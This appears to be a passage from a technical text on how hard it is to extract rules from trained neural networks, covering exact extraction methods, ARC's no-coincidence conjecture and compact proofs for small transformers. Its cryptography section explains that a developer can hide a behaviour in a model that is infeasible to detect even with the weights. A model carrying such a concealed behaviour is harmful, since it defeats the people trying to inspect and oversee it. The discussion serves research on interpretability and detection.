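If we write the features of the running perceptron as −1 and 1, its weights are still 5, 3, 2 and 1, and its bias is −1. The closest template is "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}", with p = 10/3. This rule disagrees with the perceptron on two of the 16 inputs, 1001 and 0110. The method minimises the distance between two lists of weights, not the number of disagreements, so it doesn't guarantee a level of fidelity.

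The rules were often accurate in practice. When Alexander and Mozer predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, the rules were right on 95.9% of test cases and the networks on 95.7%. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, a single rule was right on 87.6% and the network on 94.2%.

Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm simplifies a unit before extracting its rule. It groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops groups that can't affect the result. Suppose a unit has three features with weight 6.1, four with weight 1.1, and a threshold of 11. Any two of the first three features exceed the threshold, since their weights add up to 12.2. One of them plus all four of the others reaches only 10.5. The four features with weight 1.1 therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least two of the three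 features with weight 6.1".

Towell and Shavlik describe their algorithm as approximately cubic in the number of connections per unit, whereas a search through all subsets of connections is exponential. For u units with l connections each and n training examples, grouping the connections takes on the order of u·l² steps, and dropping groups takes on the order of n·u·l. They can't give an exact bound for the whole algorithm because one step retrains the thresholds.

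The algorithm assumes that hidden units are always close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik also started from networks built out of hand-written rules, so they already knew what each unit was supposed to mean. On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for the promoter task and 93% for a second DNA task. But on examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively, so they are a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

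### Counting when the weights are small

Counting the inputs on which a perceptron outputs 1 is #P-complete in general, but it is fast when the weights are small whole numbers. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up a table of smaller ones, avoids going through the inputs one by one. We add the features one at a time and record how many settings give each possible sum. For the running perceptron, the table is:

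| Features so far | Sum 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (weight 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2 (weight 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 to x3 (weight 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x1 to x4 (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

To fill in a row, we add two copies of the row above, one unchanged and one shifted to the right by the new weight. For example, 3 settings had already reached 6 before x4 was added, and each counts twice because x4 can be 0 or 1. Another 2 settings have sum 5 and reach 6 only when x4 is 1, which brings the last entry to 8. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 on 8 of its 16 inputs.

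For 100 features and a threshold of 100,000, the table has about ten million entries, while there are 2^100 possible inputs. The method is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the threshold's value, not in its number of digits. Each extra digit in the threshold makes the table ten times larger.

Liu and colleagues use tables like this to extract probabilistic rules, such as "if x1 = 1, the output is 1 with probability 7/8". They assume the features are independent. For a network with a hidden layer, the table tracks one sum for each hidden unit. With 50 features and two hidden units with thresholds of 100, the table has about 500,000 entries. With ten such units, it would have 5 × 10^21 entries, far more than the number of possible inputs, which is about 10^15.

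Further layers add much less work. The table gives the probability of every on/off pattern in the first hidden layer, and we only need to run the rest of the network once for each pattern.

Liu and colleagues show that the method needs both few hidden units and small weights. Deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard for networks with many hidden units, even if all hidden weights are −1, 0 or 1. It is also NP-hard with only two hidden units if the weights can have many digits. In the proof of the second result, both units have the same weights but thresholds b and b + 1, and the network outputs 1 when only the unit with threshold b is on. This happens exactly when the weights of the features that are on add up to b, and deciding whether any set of features has weights that add up to b is NP-complete.

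### Compiling a network into a diagram

The counting table can also be turned into an ordered decision diagram, with one node for each combination of a feature and a sum that the earlier features can produce, except for sums that already determine the output. The perceptron in the running example needs six nodes, while its decision tree has seven tests, because two branches of the diagram share the test on x4.

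In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) apply this to whole networks with yes/no inputs and threshold units. They compile each unit into a diagram, then combine the diagrams layer by layer into a single sentential decision diagram, which is more general than an ordered diagram and can be exponentially smaller. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes about s·t steps, but the result can be larger than either, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

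If the final diagram is small, many hard questions about the network become easy. Counting the inputs with output 1 takes time proportional to the diagram's size. We can also quickly find which features the network ignores and which can push the output in only one direction. Ordered diagrams also make networks easy to compare. *BDD4BNN* notes that they can serve as a canonical form, which means two networks compute the same function exactly when their fully simplified diagrams, with the features in the same order, are identical.

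Shi and colleagues compiled a small convolutional network into a diagram with 5,900 nodes. The network distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white images of 256 pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, they found that three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the network's output, so they could redraw the rest of the image to look like a 1 and the network still classified it as a 0.

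They also compared two networks trained to tell 1s from 2s, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Over all 2^256 possible images, the fewest pixel flips needed to change the network's answer averaged 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. The averages were closer on the test images, at 4.47 and 2.61. The average over all possible images is harder to compute than a count, and can take exponential time even when the diagram is small.

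The networks had only two convolutional layers, which reduced each image to a 7 × 7 grid and then a 3 × 3 grid, followed by a single output unit. The precision of the weights also limits extraction. For a single unit that reads all 256 pixels, weights with two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

### Exact rule lists for small ReLU networks

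*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts exact rules from ReLU networks whose input features each take one of a few values, such as red or yellow. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a list of rules, each paired with a linear function of the input that gives the unit's output when the rule's conditions hold. The algorithm combines these lists layer by layer and splits a rule whenever a unit is active for only some of the inputs that the rule covers.

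Combining the lists naively would mean trying every combination of rules from all of a unit's inputs. NN2Rules avoids this by requiring each rule to test the features in a fixed order without skipping any. Two rules can then apply to the same input only if one is the beginning of the other, so sorting the lists is enough to find all compatible rules.

The fixed order makes the rules longer, and there are often more of them. For the running perceptron, the rule "x1 and x4" would become "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and x4", because a rule can't test x4 without first testing x1, x2 and x3.

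Lal and Mithal tested the algorithm on networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The shortened lists in this table contain only rules that apply to at least one training example:

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
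| Contraceptive use | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Rating cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists match the network on every input. For the last two tasks, the shortened lists had only a few rules removed but lost most of their value for explaining the network's mistakes. All four tasks have so few possible inputs that a computer could run the network on all of them, so the experiments don't show that exact lists are practical for larger input spaces.

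### Monotone networks

We can check whether some feature values force a monotone network to output 1 by setting all the other features to 0 and running the network once, as in Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNFs. To check for output 0, we set the other features to 1 instead. The same check works if some features can only push the output down, as long as we know which ones.

Checking whether an arbitrary network is monotone is coNP-complete, but we can build a network that is guaranteed to be monotone. If the weights are non-negative (the biases can have any sign) and the activation functions never decrease, raising an input can't lower the output. Alexander and Mozer restricted hidden weights to positive values in a network that classified breast tumours, because of the nature of its features.

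The advantage shrinks with each feature that can push the output in both directions, because we have to try every combination of values for those features, setting the others to their worst values each time. Ten such features require 1,024 runs, and thirty require over a billion. In the network that distinguishes 0s from 1s, Shi and colleagues found that most pixels could push the output in only one direction.

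Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for monotone networks. The network from the vertex cover proof outputs 1 when every edge of a graph has at least one end switched on. If all features are on, the smallest sufficient reason is a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find.

### ReLU networks with few inputs

We can extract exact rules from a ReLU network by building its equivalent decision tree one hidden unit at a time and using linear programming to leave out every branch that no input reaches. Each leaf is a linear region and gives one rule of the form "if the input is in this region, the output is this linear function."

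Region-by-region extraction is practical only if the network has few linear regions. A network with one hidden layer of 50 units has at most 1,276 regions if it has two inputs, but the maximum rises to about 13.4 billion with ten inputs. Depth must also be limited, because a deep 60-unit network that computes a zigzag function can have more than a million regions with a single input.

### Finding one irreducible reason

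A smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even with a verifier, but trying to free the features one at a time finds a subset-minimal one with a single verifier call per feature. One pass is enough because if freeing a feature allows the output to change, it will still do so after we free other features.

When the reason is short, binary search needs fewer calls. We put the features in a list and search for the shortest beginning of the list that is a sufficient reason. We must keep its last feature and can free everything after it. We then repeat the search on the features before it, always including those already kept, and stop when the kept features are sufficient on their own. For an image with 784 pixels and a reason of 20 pixels, this takes a little over 200 calls instead of 784.

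Each call may still be very slow, because the verifier is solving a coNP-complete problem. If the verifier runs out of time, we can keep the feature. The result is still a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary features. For a monotone network, each call takes one run of the network, so the whole procedure is fast.

### Networks that use only a few features

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when we can convert a trained network into a simpler model that approximates it. This is easy when the network depends on only k of its features, a result based on earlier work on learning from queries. The method needs only membership queries, so it works regardless of the network's structure.

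We draw random pairs of inputs until we find two with different outputs. We then list the steps that turn one input into the other, one feature at a time, and use binary search to find a step that switches the output. For 1,000 features, this search takes about ten runs of the network. We find each further feature the same way, using pairs that agree on the features already found. If the output depends on k features and we haven't found them all, each pair has at least a 1 in 2^k chance of giving different outputs.

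If a network depends on only 5 of its 1,000 features, fewer than 3,000 runs are enough to find all 5 with more than 99% confidence. Another 32 runs give the output for every combination of their values. The method therefore handles two-feature parity, on which a greedy method like TREPAN can fail. However, the number of runs roughly doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### Decision trees inside a network

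Boix-Adserà's main result concerns networks that compute a small decision tree on yes/no features. Koch and colleagues proved that finding a small tree can be NP-hard even with a full description of the function, so reading the weights alone isn't enough. Boix-Adserà therefore makes an assumption about how the network represents the tree internally.

Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden units' outputs on input x. Each path from the top of the tree to a node corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "x1 and not x7". The assumption is that, for every such path S, there is a list of coefficients w_S with

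w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x,

where the length of the vector w_S is at most some number τ. In other words, a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs tells us whether the input follows that path. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent important features of the input as linear functions of their internal activity.

The algorithm starts with an empty path and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate AND, it trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the hidden outputs, to predict whether the AND is true. If the probe fails, the algorithm drops that AND and never extends it.

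Many wrong ANDs may also pass, but Boix-Adserà proves that if the length of φ(x) is never more than B, at most about 2^(3k+4)·τ²·B² ANDs with k conditions can pass. This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of features. For k = 3 and τ·B = 10, the limit is 819,200, while 10,000 features allow about 1.3 trillion ANDs with three conditions.

The algorithm then uses dynamic programming to find the tree that agrees best with the network among those whose paths are all on the list. The result is approximate, but we can choose how small the error should be. For uniformly random inputs, the running time is polynomial in the tree's size, the number of features, τ, B and the number of hidden units. For other distributions, it can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

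To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà trained networks on random trees over 100 features and tried to recover the trees, using a simplified test that kept a fixed number of the best-fitting ANDs at each step. With enough probes, the test recovered all five trees at each depth from two to four. At depth five, it recovered four trees perfectly, and its version of the fifth agreed with the true tree on 97% of inputs. That took about 540,000 probes, roughly one for every 4,600 possible ANDs.

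These networks had learned functions that were small trees, and Boix-Adserà left experiments beyond such synthetic cases to future work. A network trained on real data may not compute any small tree. Even if it does, it may not represent every path linearly, and the search could then discard a path that belongs to the tree.

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the theory to functions computed by repeating a simple step, as in some dynamic programming algorithms. A small tree can describe a single step, but no efficient tree describes the whole computation. The paper therefore extracts a graph neural network that uses a small tree to repeatedly update each point of a graph from its neighbours. The extraction algorithm is tractable only if the number of updates and the number of points are fixed and the tree is shallow.

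## Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

Most of the hardness proofs use networks that encode a formula, a graph or a tiling problem. In practice, people train networks to fit data, not to encode such problems. The theorems therefore leave open how hard it is to extract rules from trained networks.

### Why hard networks might be rare

If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time method for checking rules fails on some networks. But no single network makes them all fail, because a trivial program can print the right answer for any one network and rule. A given method might therefore fail only on networks that nobody would ever train.

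Satisfiability solvers are an encouraging precedent, because engineers routinely use them on chip-design formulas with many thousands of variables even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Similarly, three of the verifiers in the 2025 competition settled every check on the networks built from random formulas.

There is also some evidence that ordinary networks are simpler than they could be. Hanin and Rolnick's trained networks had far fewer linear regions along a line than the zigzag network. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) analyses wide networks with random weights, the usual starting point for training. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula for ReLU units gives a correlation of 0.61 between the units' weighted sums one layer later, then 0.68 and 0.74, approaching 1 with further layers.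 Before training, a deep ReLU network therefore responds to quite different inputs in almost the same way.

A small change, subtracting about 0.4 from every unit's output so that its average is 0, reverses this. The correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and approaches 0, so the network starts out close to a random function. Both results describe only the starting weights, and training may move a network far from them.

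### What cryptography adds

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that is secure for only a few keys is useless. Their assumptions therefore support stronger conclusions than P ≠ NP does.

Suppose a network multiplies two large whole numbers. Finding two primes that make it output a given product means factoring that product, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for the product of two large random primes. We could understand the network's algorithm completely, with a clear purpose and label for every unit, and still be unable to find the primes. If training ever produced a network that multiplied large numbers reliably, finding them would be just as hard.

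Cryptography can also make the algorithm itself unreadable. Dunbar and Aaronson note that this is possible for arbitrary AI models in the worst case, so a hidden behaviour can be infeasible to detect even for someone who has all the weights. Such a result applies to every efficient method, including future ones, so better solvers would not help unless they also broke the cryptography.

### Could training produce an unreadable network?

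The tendencies of ordinary training offer no protection against a developer who deliberately sets the weights to hide something.

It is less clear what training could produce by accident, but Angluin and Kharitonov's encryption result gives one limit. Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples, is an efficient learning method. If the encryption is secure, gradient training can't learn to decrypt messages from examples alone. A network is therefore unlikely to acquire a secret key unless the developer or the training data supplies it.

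But training might find a network that computes an ordinary function in a way that no efficient method can interpret. The limit on learning secret keys doesn't rule this out. Experiments can't easily settle it either, because failing to interpret one network doesn't prove that no efficient method could.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns part of this question into a precise conjecture. ARC is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

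The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, 2^20 of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445.

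Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so its reason for having P fits in one sentence. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has a reason that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit and a text of polynomial length, such that:

- for every circuit with P, some text makes V accept;
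- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no text makes V accept.

The text serves as an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a proof or be readable by people. For example, suppose a circuit on 30 bits leaves the first ten unchanged and scrambles the other 20 with no visible pattern. Across all inputs ending in ten zeros, the last 20 bits take only 1,024 different values, so the chance that none of these inputs gives an output ending in ten zeros is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and the only available reason to accept them is that they leave ten bits unchanged. V will therefore also accept some that don't have P.

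Without this tolerance for mistakes, the conjecture would be much less plausible. Given a formula F, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if its first n bits make F true, and flips them otherwise. The circuit has P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit without P, each unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP, which most theorists think is false. The conjecture allows V to wrongly accept circuits like this one, as long as it rejects 99% of random circuits.

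### What the conjecture would show

A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, because its error on the training data is far lower than that of a network with random weights. Alignment Research Center researchers want explanations of such facts in a form that a program can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures or to notice when a model produces an output by an unusual mechanism. They say they might lose faith that networks can be explained in this sense if the conjecture is false. According to Dunbar and Aaronson, proving the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, while refuting it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

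However, the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, and finding it could still take exponential time. If someone hid a behaviour in a network, they might be able to write the explanation while nobody else could find it. The conjecture would therefore not remove the cryptographic limit, even if it also held for neural networks.

The conjecture remains open, and many theoretical computer scientists reportedly doubt it. Alignment Research Center researchers suspect that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has P by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones, which gives sceptics more ways to refute the conjecture. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, one sceptic predicts that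 the principle holds for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. They replace random reversible circuits with wide random networks whose units have an average output of 0, and the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. They prove that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent, which the conjecture requires. But the networks are untrained, and for most activation functions their width must grow exponentially with depth.

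### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling tends to miss rare events. A mechanistic estimate instead calculates a quantity, such as the network's average output, from its weights.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that significantly outperform sampling on wide feedforward networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input. The paper compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that trained networks will be much harder. The Center also reports progress on trained two-layer networks.

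### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how difficult even tiny trained networks can be. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of the three networks in its case study has 10 weights and reads two numbers. A hand-made version with the same structure has two hidden units, h1 and h2, which start at 0. After reading a number x, their new values are

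max(0, h2 − h1 + x) and max(0, h1 − h2 − x).

On the list 3, 1, the units hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The scores for the two positions are h1 − h2 = −2 and h2 − h1 = 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. The trained network's weights only approximate these. By checking its six linear regions one at a time, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

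The next network has 32 weights and takes three numbers as input. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and believe they more or less understand the network.

The third network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections. With this partial explanation, the researchers could design a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time, but they could not calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as by sampling.

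Nobody designed this network to be hard to interpret. But the failure is evidence about current methods, and the network may still have a short explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A partial explanation can still be enough to prove something about every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then used an explanation of how the transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

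The explanation is that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them, with the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of the proof's length:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
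|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through triples of numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about transformers with a single attention layer. For example, such a transformer must be right on the list 12, 7, 40, 25 if it is right on every list whose largest number is 40, whose last number is 25, and which contains at most one of 12 and 7.

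The third strategy saves more work by assuming the worst about anything it doesn't calculate, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the output depends on a sum f + g. In one case f is 0 and g is within 1 of 10, and in another f is 10 and g is within 1 of 0. The sum is never below 9, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 − 1 = −1. The averaging step adds g's average to f before taking the minimum, which gives 10 − 1 = 9. In the experiment, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

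The savings in computation grow quickly with longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, but the second strategy guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Exponentially many inputs therefore don't always make a trained network hard to analyse. However, under these guarantees, the network could be wrong on more than a tenth of the inputs, and the proofs don't identify which ones.

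### Errors without a pattern

The explanation describes each transformer only approximately, leaving out parts that look like noise and have small effects in practice. A proof must cover the case where these small errors combine in the worst possible way, unless that case can be ruled out. In one strategy, a cruder bound on such errors reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors don't accumulate. Gowers's principle wouldn't lead us to expect one, since it would be a coincidence if unrelated errors all pointed in the same direction. Proofs have to rule out this coincidence, but estimates like ARC's can assume it doesn't happen unless there is a reason. Gross and colleagues suggest trying such typical-case arguments, although these would no longer give a guarantee.

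### Modular addition

The transformers in that experiment had no ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to transformers with a layer of 512 ReLU units. The task was to add two numbers modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more.

Earlier researchers had found that these transformers represent numbers as angles, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

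∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies. Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The result is largest when c is the correct answer, and combining several frequencies helps to separate it from the wrong ones.

The curve's slope is bounded, so the widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error for all inputs at once. Calculating this bound takes time proportional to the number of units plus the number of possible answers. In the main example, the calculation guaranteed a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose, but any bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures some of the layer's behavior.

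Of the 151 transformers that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every relevant unit, as the explanation requires. Running all 3,481 possible inputs would be easy, but the experiment was meant to test whether an explanation could replace that exhaustive check.

### Attempts at larger models

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is that researchers have so far written the proofs by hand. Other recent work proves narrower claims about larger transformers.

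*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses solvers to check claims about circuits for tasks such as closing a quotation mark. For a model on the scale of GPT-2, Somani first removed a standard component and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The proofs therefore apply to the modified model, and only on a stated set of inputs. Circuit size also varied greatly between two versions of the same kind of task. A constructed circuit for quotation marks needed only three connections, but an exact circuit extracted for brackets required all 144 attention heads.

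*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an observation about an internal mechanism on a single input also holds for all small changes to that input. The method works on pretrained transformers but, like the robustness checks described earlier, covers only a small region around each input.

The modular addition transformers have roughly 180,000 weights, the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. GPT-3 has about a million times as many weights as the modular addition transformers and about 400 million times as many as the 432-weight network that ARC couldn't fully explain.
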